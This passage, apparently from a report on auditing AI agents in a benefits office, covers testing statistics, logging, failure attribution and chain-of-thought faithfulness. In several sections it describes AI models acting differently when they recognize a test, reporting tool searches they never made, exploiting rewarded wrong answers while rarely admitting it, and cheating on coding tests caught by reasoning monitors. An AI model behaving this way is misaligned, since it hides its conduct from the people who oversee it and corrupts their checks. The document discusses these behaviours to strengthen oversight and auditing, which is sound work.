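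Rudin also made a weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This proposal applies to agents almost unchanged. Until a vendor compares its agent with a rules engine and a good search form, it has not shown that the office needs an agent.

### The case for demonstrated accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a general preference for explainable systems could harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons did have a convincing explanation for radical mastectomy. They thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than theory,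 and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

He wanted regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. He also wanted trials comparing each system with current practice, and continued auditing.

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about the risk under existing care, and that the error would be using it to decide who needed care. That seems correct, but someone has to notice the pattern before anyone can restrict how the network is used. Accuracy figures would not have revealed the pattern, because the predictions were accurate.

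*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritising it is a "lethal prejudice". One reason to accept this defence is that a doctor has to decide what to do with a system's output, so the system's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate the treatment is.

London's argument works well for an agent that forecasts electricity demand, since the next day's demand shows whether it was right. It works less well for benefit refusals, because no later event shows whether a refusal was correct, and appeals test only the refusals that people contest. A claimant who knows that the agent is 98% accurate still doesn't know whether it decided her own case correctly. London's condition would also rule out much of what companies sell agents for, because a general-purpose agent takes on tasks it hasn't been tested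 on.

### Human experts are opaque too

London added that human experts are not transparent either. A clinician weighs a patient's age, history and other illnesses in ways nobody else can inspect, and people can rationalize a decision without revealing why they made it. If we accept this from doctors and officials, it seems unfair to ask more of an agent.

But courts and employers don't rely on an expert's insight into his own mind. CSET gives the examples of a job candidate suing for discrimination and a soldier explaining his actions to a court-martial. In both cases, there is a process for finding out how someone made a decision and whether it met a standard. The people running it can compare his testimony with documents and other witnesses, and he can be punished for lying, unlike an agent. A single agent handling every claim may also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a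 hundred officials would each have different quirks.

An agent is easier to examine than a human official in one respect. Engineers can make it decide the same file 200 times in an afternoon, changing only the claimant's nationality and clearing its memory after each decision, which is impossible with an official. The fact that human reasoning is also opaque is therefore a good argument against demanding a full account of an agent's internal workings where no official has to give one, but it does not weaken the case for requiring records, reasons or repeated runs.

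### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the benefits office runs its agent 3,000 times and finds no harmful action. If the true rate of harm per run is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

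The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 runs the bound is 0.1%. If the agent then handles 10,000 runs a day, the test result is compatible with up to ten harmful actions a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one harmful action a day would take 30,000 runs without a harmful action, and lowering it to one a year would take about 11 million. One harmful action among the original 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

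The safety record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, shows how much the number of trials matters. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it had none. In Los Angeles its cars had driven 67.1 million miles by June 2026, so the rule of three puts the rate below 0.045 per million miles, compared with the company's figure of 0.15 for human drivers there. In Atlanta its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, which is above the human figure of 0.22. A fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash.

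### Runs that are not independent

Running each of the same 30 claim files a hundred times gives 3,000 runs, but far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' errors are distributed. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

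The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that these models would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total, 86% of the time on average.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a test shows which answers are unreliable, but only for the questions in the test. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, so an office that uses a second company's model to check the first cannot assume that the two will make different mistakes.

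Single-try scores also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. (A small part of that gap came from Claude's refusals to answer.)

These percentages are not error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed. They also tested single answers without tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would complete a long task. Four people who each tried one question from every group also made mistakes, answering 90.8% correctly even after the researchers had removed the questions that fewer than three of the four solved. Nobody tested whether people could be right sixteen times out of sixteen.

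### When conditions change

The rule of three also assumes that the agent will operate under the same conditions as in the test. Waymo's overall record is the strongest public case for judging an AI system by its outcomes, but it did not show whether the cars were fit for freeways.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a smaller independent analysis by the insurer-funded IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. Its results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

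On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so crash statistics would not include these incidents. The 82% is also weak evidence about freeway driving because the company's figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

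Waymo had dealt with this unusual situation before. It had paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* mentions a recall of more than 3,800 cars after cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had also stopped service in four southern cities in May because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Floods and lane closures make up a small share of all miles, so cars can handle both poorly and still have a low average crash rate.

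Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology on the road may differ from what drove many of those miles. Similarly, an agent may differ from the version an office tested if its provider updates the model every few months. The office has to test each new version and should also repeat the tests when the benefit rules change.

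To return to the freeways, Waymo must show California that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It could do this by testing its cars in those situations, without explaining how its software works internally. Explanation is still useful because the changes made after May did not stop the incursions, and engineers are more likely to prevent the next one if they know why a car entered a closure.

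### When the agent can recognize a test

A test also loses its value if the system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An agent could do something similar without being designed to. A language model could infer that a case is not real from invented names in a claim file, an inbox that never receives a reply or a payroll database with twelve employees, and it might then act more carefully than usual.

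In that case, 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound on the rate of harm in tests, but not in real work, and another 30,000 runs of the same kind would not change that. The office can reduce the problem by giving the agent real claims as they arrive and comparing its draft letters, which are not sent, with the officials' decisions. After launch, experienced staff can check a random sample of finished cases.

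### What proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones no tester imagined. But someone has to state the property exactly, and the proof has to describe the system that is actually running. Both are feasible for the ordinary software around an agent. A grid company could place a small program between its agent and the circuit breakers, and prove that, whatever the language model produces, the program never passes on a switching command unless an operator has approved that exact command.

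A proof about what an agent can do would not show that its command was sensible or that the operator had read it. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a fair refusal letter or a wise switching plan, so proof can limit an agent's actions but cannot establish that it uses good judgment within those limits.

### Matching the method to the role

The table below gives a starting point for each kind of role. When a role fits several rows, the requirements of all of them apply. The benefits agent, for example, produces thousands of decisions that the office can sample and measure, but the office must still give the claimant reasons even if the error rate is low. For rare and irreversible harm, testing soon requires an impractical number of clean runs, so the main protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do.

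| Situation | Example | Rely mainly on | Also require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the result directly | Converting instrument files, or mathematics with a computer-checked proof | A check of every result | A record of what the check covered |
| Outcomes are frequent and measurable | Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand | Accuracy on varied cases, compared with current practice and with a simple model | Monitoring in use, and new tests whenever the model or the conditions change |
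| Harm is rare and irreversible | Switching lines on a live power grid | Strict limits on the agent's actions, proved where possible, and human approval | Tests of unusual conditions, and a search for the cause after every near miss |
| Someone has a right to reasons | Refusing unemployment benefit | Readable rules for the decision itself, and reasons the person can check | A full record, and repeated runs that change one fact at a time |

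## Recording what an agent did and finding the step that failed

When the benefits agent opens the wrong person's payroll record, the office has to find that step before it can correct the decision or fix the agent. The best-known explanation tools won't find it, because researchers designed them for models that make one prediction at a time.

### Why feature scores do not explain a run

LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many small changes to the input, measures how the output moves, and fits a simple model that holds near that one case. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds. The score of feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features is

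$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$, so the bracket is what feature $i$ adds to that subset. The weights average this difference over every order in which the features could be added. The calculation makes sense for a credit score because the model can still estimate a score for an applicant of unknown age by averaging over ages.

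Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley values stop making sense for the parts of an agent, because most subsets of those parts do nothing useful. Suppose the benefits agent needs three parts, for reading, searching and drafting, and fails if any one is missing. In a successful run, the score $v$ is 1 for all three together and 0 for every smaller subset, so each part gets a third of the credit. In a failed run, $v$ is 0 for every subset, so every part gets zero credit, including the one that made the mistake.

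Engineers can still use these methods on a single step, for example to see which words in the prompt affected the agent's choice of payroll record. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) treats them as a starting point and suggests that a "feature" could be a piece of the agent's context or a signal from another agent. But Zhu and colleagues note that a map of important pixels, a set of weights on words and a list of executed actions have no common scale, so engineers cannot combine them to locate a failure.

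### What the comparison found

Chaduvula and colleagues tried feature scores on a single-prediction task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT, and a different method on agents. For the classification task, they altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the feature scores still ranked words by importance in the same order. They measured this with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, whether or not they are correct. The rankings scored 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

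The agents worked on two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has customer-service tasks such as rebooking a flight, and an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28 of 50. AssistantBench has open-ended research tasks on the web, and an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed only 2 of 33. A third model, GPT-5, then read the log of each run without knowing the outcome and marked six requirements as met or violated. The results for the airline tasks were:

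| Requirement | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state, such as which booking is current | 53% | 19% | 2.7 |
| Follow a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Choose the right tool | 26% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Call tools correctly | 32% | 45% | 0.7 |

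Runs succeeded 73.5% of the time with consistent state tracking and 37.5% of the time without it, a relative drop of 49%.

The percentages are based on few runs. They imply that GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 16 runs, 10 of which failed. They also imply 19 failed runs in total, but the paper's table of results lists 22. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but the paper makes six comparisons per benchmark. State tracking showed no such pattern on AssistantBench. The agent chose the wrong tool in 48% of the failed runs on that benchmark and in none of the successful ones, but this is very weak evidence of a link between tool choice and failure because only two runs succeeded.

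Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks, and used SHAP to rank them. Acting in line with the goal came first and state tracking second. They point out that the ranking shows which marks most influenced the model's predictions, not why any particular run failed. They did not apply SHAP to an agent's individual steps, so their conclusion that such methods cannot diagnose a failed run depends more on the argument about missing parts than on an experiment.

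The rubric is useful for deciding which logs to read first, but its scores only correlate with outcomes. A hard task could cause both a muddled state and a failure, and then better state tracking might not help much. Similarly, the bottom row of the table shows that successful runs had more incorrect tool calls than failed ones, but this doesn't mean the agent should make more of them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it by reading a finished transcript. Distinguishing them requires a new run with the suspected cause changed, and a log good enough to start that run from.

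### What the log should contain

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anything able to influence an agent's later behavior should be observable to whoever needs to see it. The table applies this rule to one short run, in which a claimant, Anna Kovács, has the same name as another employee. The claimant's payroll record is number 2081.

| Field | What to store | Example |
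|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Run number, versions of the agent software and the model, settings, available tools | Run 4417, claims agent 3.2, model version of 9 September |
| Instruction | The exact text, including standing instructions, and who gave it | "Decide claim 88-203", from the case queue |
| Context retrieved | Every document, record and memory note in the prompt, as it stood then, with its source | The claim file, and rule 12 as in force that day |
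| Tool call and arguments | The tool's name and every value the agent passed to it | Payroll search, name "Anna Kovács"; then open record 2018 |
| Result | The complete response, including errors and empty results | Two matches, 2018 and 2081; record 2018 shows a resignation on 14 March |
| Approval | The person, the exact version approved, and what was on the screen | J. Weber approved draft 2 unchanged, with record 2018 closed |
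| Time | The start and end of each step, from one clock | Draft 2 at 10:03:05, approval at 10:03:45 |

Logs most often lack the information in the third row. Many record what the agent produced at each step but not the context it was given. Software often trims old notes to fit a long run into the prompt, and an agent cannot have relied on a document that the software had already cut. TraceElephant, a research collection of failed runs, includes the context for every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

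The office should also record the source of each piece of context, because the source affects the agent's behavior. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own reasoning. The office should keep the agent's plan and written reasoning too, although whether that reasoning reflects the real cause of an action needs separate testing.

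### From the log to an explanation

A tribunal cannot be expected to work through the raw log. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and the results of checks on it. For run 4417, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent searched payroll by name, found two people, opened record 2018 and drafted a refusal under rule 12 because that record shows a resignation. |
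| Context | The claim file, both search results, record 2018, rule 12, both drafts and all tool calls |
| Verification | The letter's statements match record 2018: yes. The date of birth in record 2018 matches the claim file: no. In 20 repeat runs, the agent opened record 2018 in 13. |

This packet is valuable because it includes the failed check on the date of birth, which somebody had to think of including. Raza and colleagues describe a fuller packet that adds rejected alternatives, triggered safety rules, differences in treatment between groups, signatures and energy use. They also propose a gate that releases a decision only if the packet has a valid signature and matches the log, the agent's actions agree with its plan, and the differences between groups are below a set limit. Otherwise, a person must review the decision.

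Anna Kovács's refusal could pass all of those checks. The log is genuine, and the agent followed its plan to find the payroll record, look up the rule and write the letter. A difference between groups can't be calculated from a single decision. The gate is therefore a minimum, and each office has to add checks for the mistakes that are likely in its own work. Raza and colleagues did not test the packet in a working system.

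The packet doesn't specify how to link its contents. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for this. It describes any history using entities (things such as records and letters), activities (things that happen over a period) and agents, which in PROV means anyone or anything that bears some responsibility for an activity. A person or an organization can be an agent in this sense, as can a piece of software. Run 4417 looks like this in PROV:

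| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting (activity) | used | Payroll record 2018 (entity) |
| Drafting (activity) | used | Rule 12 (entity) |
| Draft 2 (entity) | was generated by | Drafting (activity) |
| Drafting (activity) | was associated with | Claims agent 3.2 (agent) |
| Claims agent 3.2 (agent) | acted on behalf of | The benefits office (agent) |
| Signed letter (entity) | was derived from | Draft 2 (entity) |
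| Signed letter (entity) | was attributed to | J. Weber (agent) |

A reviewer can follow these links from the signed letter back to record 2018 and see that it belongs to somebody else. A program can also follow them forward from a record later found to be wrong and list every letter that used it. But "used" means only that the drafting step had the record as an input, and the table doesn't show why the agent chose 2018 over 2081.

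### Where logs fail

Logs can grow quickly because the software sends the whole history back to the model at every pass. If each of 100 passes adds 1,000 words, the prompts contain about five million words, of which all but 100,000 are repeats. The office can store each piece of text once and keep, for every pass, an ordered list of the pieces in the prompt. Deleting steps that seem unimportant is riskier, since the office may learn that a step mattered only after something has gone wrong.

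Some actions never reach the log. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the log may contain a single command while the script changes 300 claims. The office has to get the record of those changes from the claims database, where each one is made. An agent can also report a search it never made, so the office should take its list of tool calls from the software that executes them, not from the agent's text.

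Sub-agents create a similar gap. Suppose the claims agent delegates the payroll search, and the sub-agent replies "resigned on 14 March" without mentioning that it found two matches. The main agent's log then looks faultless. Every sub-agent needs its own log, with the number of the run that called it, the instruction it received and the answer it returned. Raza and colleagues suggest linking the packets from each agent so that a reviewer can reconstruct what all the agents did.

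An agent with permission to edit files may also be able to edit its log, by accident or otherwise. The log should be on a system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, each link includes the one before it:

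$$h_k = H(r_k, h_{k-1})$$

Altering entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the office has to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. The example packet in *Transparency in Agentic AI* includes signatures from both the agent and the operator. The agent's signature adds little if the agent can use its own signing key, because it could also sign a false entry. The hashes and signatures don't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

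Recording everything an agent does can conflict with protecting personal data. The log of run 4417 contains the full payroll record of a stranger who has the same name as the claimant. Raza and colleagues recommend keeping a single record and giving each audience its own view of it. The claimant could then learn that the agent had opened another person's file without seeing what was in it. If the office keeps personal details in a separate store and puts only their hashes in the chain, it can delete the details later without breaking the chain. It should add a random value before hashing, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth and a computer can try them all in a moment to find the one that matches a hash.

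The last problem is that an agent may behave differently when rerun from what looks like the same starting point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from each state using a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

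The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides when a tool fails. Once the researchers saved that too, every difference between the replay and the original run disappeared. An engineer who compared only the copied states, or only the final score, which was the same every time, would have thought the replay was perfect. Engineers can catch such errors by replaying a run without changes and comparing it, step by step, with the original log.

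A company that uses a model on a provider's servers often can't repeat a run exactly, so it has to compare many runs of each version.

### Naming the step that failed

An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it breaks, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Failure attribution is the task of going back through a failed run and naming the agent and the step responsible. ("Agent" here means a component of the system, and naming it does not settle which person or organization is accountable.)

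The Who&When benchmark (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the task its usual form, with 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems that people had labeled. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would turn failure into success. If $\tau$ is the failed run and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run continued after correcting step $t$, this is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

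Language models were bad at finding the step that failed. *AgenTracer* (2026) reported that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10% accurate, and trained a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18 percentage points.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) expanded the benchmark to 12,326 failed runs by creating the failures on purpose. Its pipeline replays part of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the cases where that error made the run fail. Because the location of the error is known in advance, no annotator has to guess which step caused the failure.

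*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. Its program, which doesn't use a language model, represents each step by its words and fragments of words, learns from labeled failures which features distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run, and picks the step with the highest score. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text-based failures in *Who&When Pro*, but in 27.1% of the 218 runs in TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally and were not planted.

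Part of this gap comes from run length and the amount of training data rather than from planting. The artificial runs have about 6 steps each and the natural ones about 27, so random guessing is right 31% of the time on the artificial runs and 9% on the natural ones. The program also had thousands of labeled artificial runs to learn from, but fewer than 200 natural ones. Still, it seems to have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, it still found 86.8% of the planted errors. On types of agent software missing from its training data, its accuracy across all runs fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that comes from always blaming the last step, though it did better than that baseline when each type of software counted equally. *Who&When Pro* also contains construction data that reveals the location of the planted errors. *BLADE* (2026)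 had to remove this data before testing its own method.

None of this shows how well the best current language models would do on natural failures. Duan and colleagues compared their program only with three older open models, and the best of those reached 23.9% on TraceElephant without training on the task.

A shortlist of suspect steps is more useful at present than a single answer. On 126 natural failures from the original Who&When, *RecordRoute* ranked the faulty step first in 37.5% of runs and in the top three in 77.8%. Reading three steps instead of nine saves an engineer some time, but a benefits office shouldn't tell a tribunal that the top-ranked step caused a claim to be refused.

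Many failed runs may have no single decisive step. When *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had people label the decisive step, their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that much of the apparent weakness of language models at finding them comes from benchmarks that accept only one. In run 4417, searching by employee number, opening the other record or comparing the dates of birth would each have prevented the refusal. Under the rule of taking the earliest step, the search by name is the step that failed. An engineer might prefer to add the comparison of birth dates, because it would also catch mix-ups that begin in other ways.

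The office can test these candidates by actually making the correction described in the definition. It restores the state from just before the agent opened record 2018 and lets the agent finish, perhaps 20 times with record 2081 substituted and 20 times without the change. If the agent refuses the claim in 19 of the unchanged runs and 1 of the changed ones, the choice of record caused the refusal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend a control with a harmless change of the same length, in case any edit would alter the result. If the error has already changed something outside the agent, for example by closing the claim in the database, the office has to undo that too, or the error will still affect the corrected runs.

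Several existing tools rerun agents from an intermediate step, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely its replays matched the original run. Their paper proposes a standard but doesn't yet apply it to a real agent failure.

### The whole system or the inside of the model

All the methods so far treat the language model as a closed box and record what goes in and out. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that interpretability research has concentrated too much on the box. They want it to cover the whole system, from design through to use, and propose a framework called ATLIS with five layers:

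1. Monitoring the agent's visible actions in real time.
2. Analyzing the circuits inside the model.
3. Connecting those circuits to reasoning that people can follow.
4. Analyzing how several agents coordinate.
5. Checking that the system stays within its objectives and safety limits.

According to the Vector Institute, the Canadian research institute behind the framework, the monitoring needs few enough resources to run all the time, while a full analysis of circuits needs many more and makes sense only after an incident. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a system that refers patients to palliative care and gradually drifts from its earlier behavior. The first layer flags the drift, the next three trace it to how the system weights its memory and hands over cases, and the last checks the safety limits and alerts a clinician. An earlier paper, *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023),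 also proposed explaining a system by its parts. Each subsystem would give reasons in a shared symbolic language, and these could then be combined into a larger explanation.

Researchers who study model internals reasonably reply that every choice an agent makes happens inside the model. A log can look the same whether the model refused because of the resignation or because of the claimant's nationality, and repeated runs reveal the difference only if someone thinks to change the nationality. Examining the internals might reveal a factor nobody suspected, and might still work on a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

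For run 4417, though, the model's internals would be a poor place to start. An analysis of the drafting step would probably show that the model relied on the words "resigned on 14 March", which was correct given the record it received. In other runs, the model makes no mistake and the error comes from an out-of-date payroll database. Examining the model's computation at a given step also requires the exact prompt and model version, both of which come from the log.

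So ATLIS is right that the log has to come first, but the argument doesn't show that its five layers are the right ones, or that they would catch more failures than a good log and repeated runs. ATLIS also keeps the study of circuits as its second layer, so the disagreement is mostly about where researchers should put their effort. Only the provider can inspect the internals of a closed model, so a benefits office that rents one needs a contract that obliges the provider to do so after a serious incident.

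## Testing whether an agent's reasons and internal states explain its actions

The benefits office's log includes the agent's written reasoning. Before the second draft, it might read: "Payroll shows a resignation. Rule 12 excludes people who resign without good cause, so I should refuse." The log is proof that the model wrote this, but not that it describes the cause of the refusal. To test that, the office can change the input and see whether the decision changes. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can also examine the model's computation.

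### The hint test

Testers usually test written reasoning by adding an influence whose effect they can measure. For the benefits agent, a tester might add the line "A senior colleague thinks this claim should be refused" to each file. She runs every case without the line and then with it. When adding the line changes the decision to a refusal, she checks whether the reasoning mentions the colleague.

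Suppose she uses 200 claims that the agent pays when the line is absent. With the line, it refuses 80 of them, and in 30 of those 80 the reasoning mentions the colleague's view. The score is

$$\frac{\text{changed decisions whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all changed decisions}} = \frac{30}{80} = 37.5\%$$

In the other 50 cases, the agent gave reasons for refusing but didn't mention what had apparently changed its decision. With only 80 changed decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the share in which the agent did mention it runs from about 28% to 48%.

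Some of the 80 would have changed without the hint, because an agent's decisions vary from run to run. The tester can estimate how many by running the 200 claims a second time without the hint. If 10 turn into refusals, the hint probably caused about 70 of the 80 changes, and the score could be as high as 30 out of 70, or 43%.

The score ignores the 120 claims that the agent still paid, although the hint may have brought some of them close to refusal. It also depends on what counts as a mention. A statement such as "My colleague would refuse, but I will decide on the file" mentions the hint but denies its influence, and a lenient grader would count it as faithful. Most importantly, the test covers only one influence. The office can't use a score of 37.5% for a colleague's opinion to predict how often the reasoning would mention the claimant's nationality, or treat it as the probability that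 a particular refusal letter is honest.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the input. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then let the model answer. If the benefits agent still refuses after the tester changes "resignation" to "dismissal" in its reasoning, the refusal may not depend on that sentence. The agent may also have noticed that the sentence contradicts the payroll record, so the tester has to read what it wrote next. According to *Lie to Me*, a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. An office therefore needs test results from cases like its own.

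### What models left out

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made the hint test widely known. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints ranging from a professor's opinion to a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

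Further training on difficult math and coding problems improved the score at first, but then it leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in environments that rewarded choosing a wrong answer marked by a hint. The models learned to exploit this reward in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

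The models in these tests are old now, and the hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One of its tests asks a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably chosen its argument to fit the answer. This happened in about 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning switched on.

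So the same Claude model does poorly on one test and nearly perfectly on the other. The two tests catch different faults, so a vendor who reports a single "faithfulness" score should have to name the test. An office can easily run the second test by asking its agent, in separate runs on the same file, whether the claimant resigned and whether her employer dismissed her.

### When the agent needs to write things down

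A model can follow a hint without much reasoning, so results from questions with hints may not carry over to hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, explains why. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. If a task needs more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long division. A monitor, whether a person or another model, can read those results too.

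This argument is about monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning can help with this even if it is an incomplete explanation. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that in OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on coding tests, while one that also read the agent's reasoning caught 95%.

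The argument applies only to behavior that requires a model to write out its reasoning. An agent that tampers with a research project over 40 steps may need to write down some of its plan, but a model can treat a foreign claimant slightly worse without a plan, within the computation for a single word. Written reasoning is therefore weakest as evidence about discrimination, which a claimant is least able to check for herself.

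*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes a similar point for developers. Before arguing that a model is safe because a monitor reads its reasoning, they need to test what dangerous things it can do without written reasoning. A benefits office could run an equivalent test by having the model decide cases with written reasoning switched off. If it makes much the same decisions, the written reasoning probably wasn't determining them.

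### Steps that look important and steps that are

People who read an agent's reasoning usually look for the sentence where it made up its mind. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether that sentence is visible in the text. They measured the importance of a reasoning step by its advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and all the reasoning so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. The researchers estimated both by running the model to a final answer 50 times from each point. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

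In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps that looked almost the same both raised the possibility of an error. The first didn't change the probability, but the second, which found a wrong sign in the position of one point, increased it from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. In answers by the smallest model they studied, with its extended reasoning mode off, only about 2% of the steps were. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the ceiling, which is the score obtained by using half of the reruns to predict the other half. Training helped, mostly on solutions with wrong answers. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better judges ranked highest were consequential, about as many as the ceiling allows. In correct solutions, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a ceiling of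 72%.

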